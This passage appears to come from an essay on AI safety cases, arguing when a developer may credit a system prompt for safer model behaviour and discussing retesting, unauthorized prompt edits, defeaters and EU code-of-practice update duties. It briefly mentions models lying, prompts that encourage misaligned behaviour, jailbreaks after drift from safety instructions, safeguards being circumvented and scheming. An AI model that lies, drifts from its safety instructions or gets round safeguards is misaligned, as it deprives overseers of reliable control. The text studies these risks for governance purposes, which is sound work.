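The argument for giving prompts some positive credit is that they measurably change behavior. The review *Prompt Governance?* quotes a study in which a misaligned behavior occurred nearly 0% of the time when prompts strongly discouraged it and nearly 100% of the time when they strongly encouraged it. In that setting, an assessment that ignored the prompt would have left out the most important fact about the system. The same result shows how much damage someone who can edit the prompt could do. *Prompt Governance?* also quotes research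 that found prompts "particularly brittle" for shaping a model's persona when users push against them, and other work in which chatbots that drifted from their safety instructions became easier to jailbreak.

Neumann and colleagues do not reject evidence of this kind. They want developers to record each version of a prompt and the reasons for every change, test its effects across contexts and languages, and repeat the tests after each update. They object to giving credit for the text itself. That objection still allows a safety case to give credit for a measured difference in behavior, provided that the difference will hold in the product.

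### Conditions for credit

The examples above suggest what a developer has to show before it can claim such a difference.

A safety case needs results both with and without the prompt. Without the latter, nobody can work out what happens in sessions where the prompt is missing, and those sessions account for most of the risk in the seventeenfold example. xAI's model card for Grok 4 doesn't meet this requirement, because it gives no lying rate without the prompt's honesty instructions. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes closer, but at best it would justify crediting the prompt and the harness in combination.

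The claim must also name the configurations it covers, and those must be the ones in use. xAI measured a benefit from honesty instructions in Grok 4 Fast, but apparently in a configuration it was not running. Outsiders can rarely check for such mismatches. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies, and finds none that lets a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system being served.

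Published prompts do not close that gap. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares the official prompts for five Anthropic releases with leaked versions and finds that the leaked ones are five to eight times longer and shift the emphasis from safety to tool use. Leaked texts may be inaccurate or out of date, so this comparison is only suggestive. The deployed weights can also differ from the tested ones. Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware changes the deployed system, so evaluators should record the numerical precision of the version they tested.

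A third condition is that the developer controls who can change the prompt and checks that it is present. Both of Grok's failures in 2025 would have voided any credit based on earlier tests. A review requirement could have stopped the unauthorized edit in May. Catching the stray instructions in July required automatically comparing the text that reached the model with the text xAI had approved. Such a comparison would also let the developer estimate how often the prompt is missing, but not how often a model fails to follow a prompt that is present. Anthropic is building a related control to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

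The developer must also retest after each change, including changes to things other than the prompt. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for API customers, explains that starting with GPT-6.2, text in one common instruction field goes after the conversation input. A customer who upgrades without editing the prompt may therefore be running a different configuration. Since the effect of a rule can depend on how close it is to the model's next action, old test results may not apply. *Configuration, Not Conscience* recommends rerunning tests after each revision, as programmers do with code, and searching prompts for outdated references and contradictory instructions.

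An urgent fix cannot always wait for retesting. A developer can reasonably deploy a new instruction at once if it expects the instruction to help, and leave the safety case unchanged until the test results arrive. The developer should still run a quick check for obvious side effects, as the uneven shifts in Grok's political answers show.

Finally, a developer should claim no credit for its own prompt where customers write theirs. Customers have good commercial reasons to make a model act more independently, and developers help them do so. OpenAI's guide offers sample instructions to "persist until you've completed the task the user asked for" and to hold back from destructive or irreversible steps, but a customer can copy the first and drop the second. The developer's safety case for the API must therefore rely on tests across many prompts and on safeguards that customers cannot remove.

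If a model's weights are public, a safety case can't give its system prompt any credit, for a similar reason. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the prompt. Clymer and colleagues treat secure weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments.

In customers' products, the one partial exception is a fixed safety text like the one in Grok Code Fast 1. A safety case can give it credit because customers cannot leave it out, but the developer would still have to show that it keeps working when a customer's instructions conflict with it. xAI reported no results for the model without the text.

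A developer that meets every condition can count the prompt as part of its trustworthiness argument, for the behaviors it has tested. Counting the prompt again as a separate layer would use the same evidence twice. If the developer measured the model's alignment with the prompt in place, the measured rate already includes the prompt's effect.

### When an assumption fails

When a system fails in use, the developer has a defeater to deal with. Barrett and colleagues write that the developer may refute the defeater, for instance by showing that the logs were wrong and the model never took the action, but must otherwise change the argument, the AI system or both to overcome it. The safety case stays incomplete until the developer has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

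A prompt-level fix changes the system, and the fix and new tests together may be enough to support an argument about the developer's own app. If the argument covered every customer, the developer must also either narrow the claim or record as a residual doubt that the same failure could occur under prompts it does not control. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a case should gain new claims and evidence as its authors deal with defeaters, so a case that has not changed after a serious failure is suspicious.

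Researchers who work on safety cases increasingly want developers to plan for system changes from the start. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the foundations of earlier AI safety cases and calls for managing risk throughout a system's life. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that each case state the model version and deployment context it covers, and the events that would require a new assessment. Otherwise, the reviewers warn, a well-built case "degrades silently" as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a routine for this, in which the developer compares each new configuration with the previous one, links dated evidence to specific versions, and keeps the means to roll a change back. *Defeater Cards* recommends that reviewers write down the assumptions behind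 each judgment about a defeater, so that others know when to reopen it.

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview is less specific. It says Anthropic will probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could change the overall risk, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of training. It does not formally require a new analysis when the prompt or scaffold changes, even though it says a new scaffold could bring out behavior that Anthropic's tests missed.

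The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets out more detailed duties. The code is voluntary, and signing it is one way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing such a model, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. The report must include the system prompt and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

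The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The code's examples include:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or access to tools have changed materially;
- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
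- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new developments cast serious doubt on whether the original tests apply outside the test environment.

An update requires a full new risk assessment, but the developer can reuse any parts of the previous one that are still appropriate. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risk again. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

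The deadlines for updates are less strict than the triggers. After an incident, the developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to give it to the AI Office, with a possible extension of 15. If the developer triggers the update by deliberately changing the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change. Reports of serious incidents follow a separate, faster schedule, with five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

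The code does not specify whether an edit to a system prompt counts as a change to the model. Its examples of changes that matter are further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. An edit that only makes the model safer would not undermine the justification, so a developer could presumably release it at once. But if the failure that prompted the edit was a serious incident or a near miss, the duty to update can apply even after the new prompt has stopped the behavior.

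Other provisions make it hard for developers to rely on a prompt alone in a Model Report. They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities and tendencies, which is close to comparing the model with and without a prompt. They must leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, and their safeguards must withstand deliberate attack. The code also generally counts versions of a model with few or no safeguards as part of the model. So even a developer whose own app has an excellent system prompt must explain why the risk is acceptable in versions that run without it.
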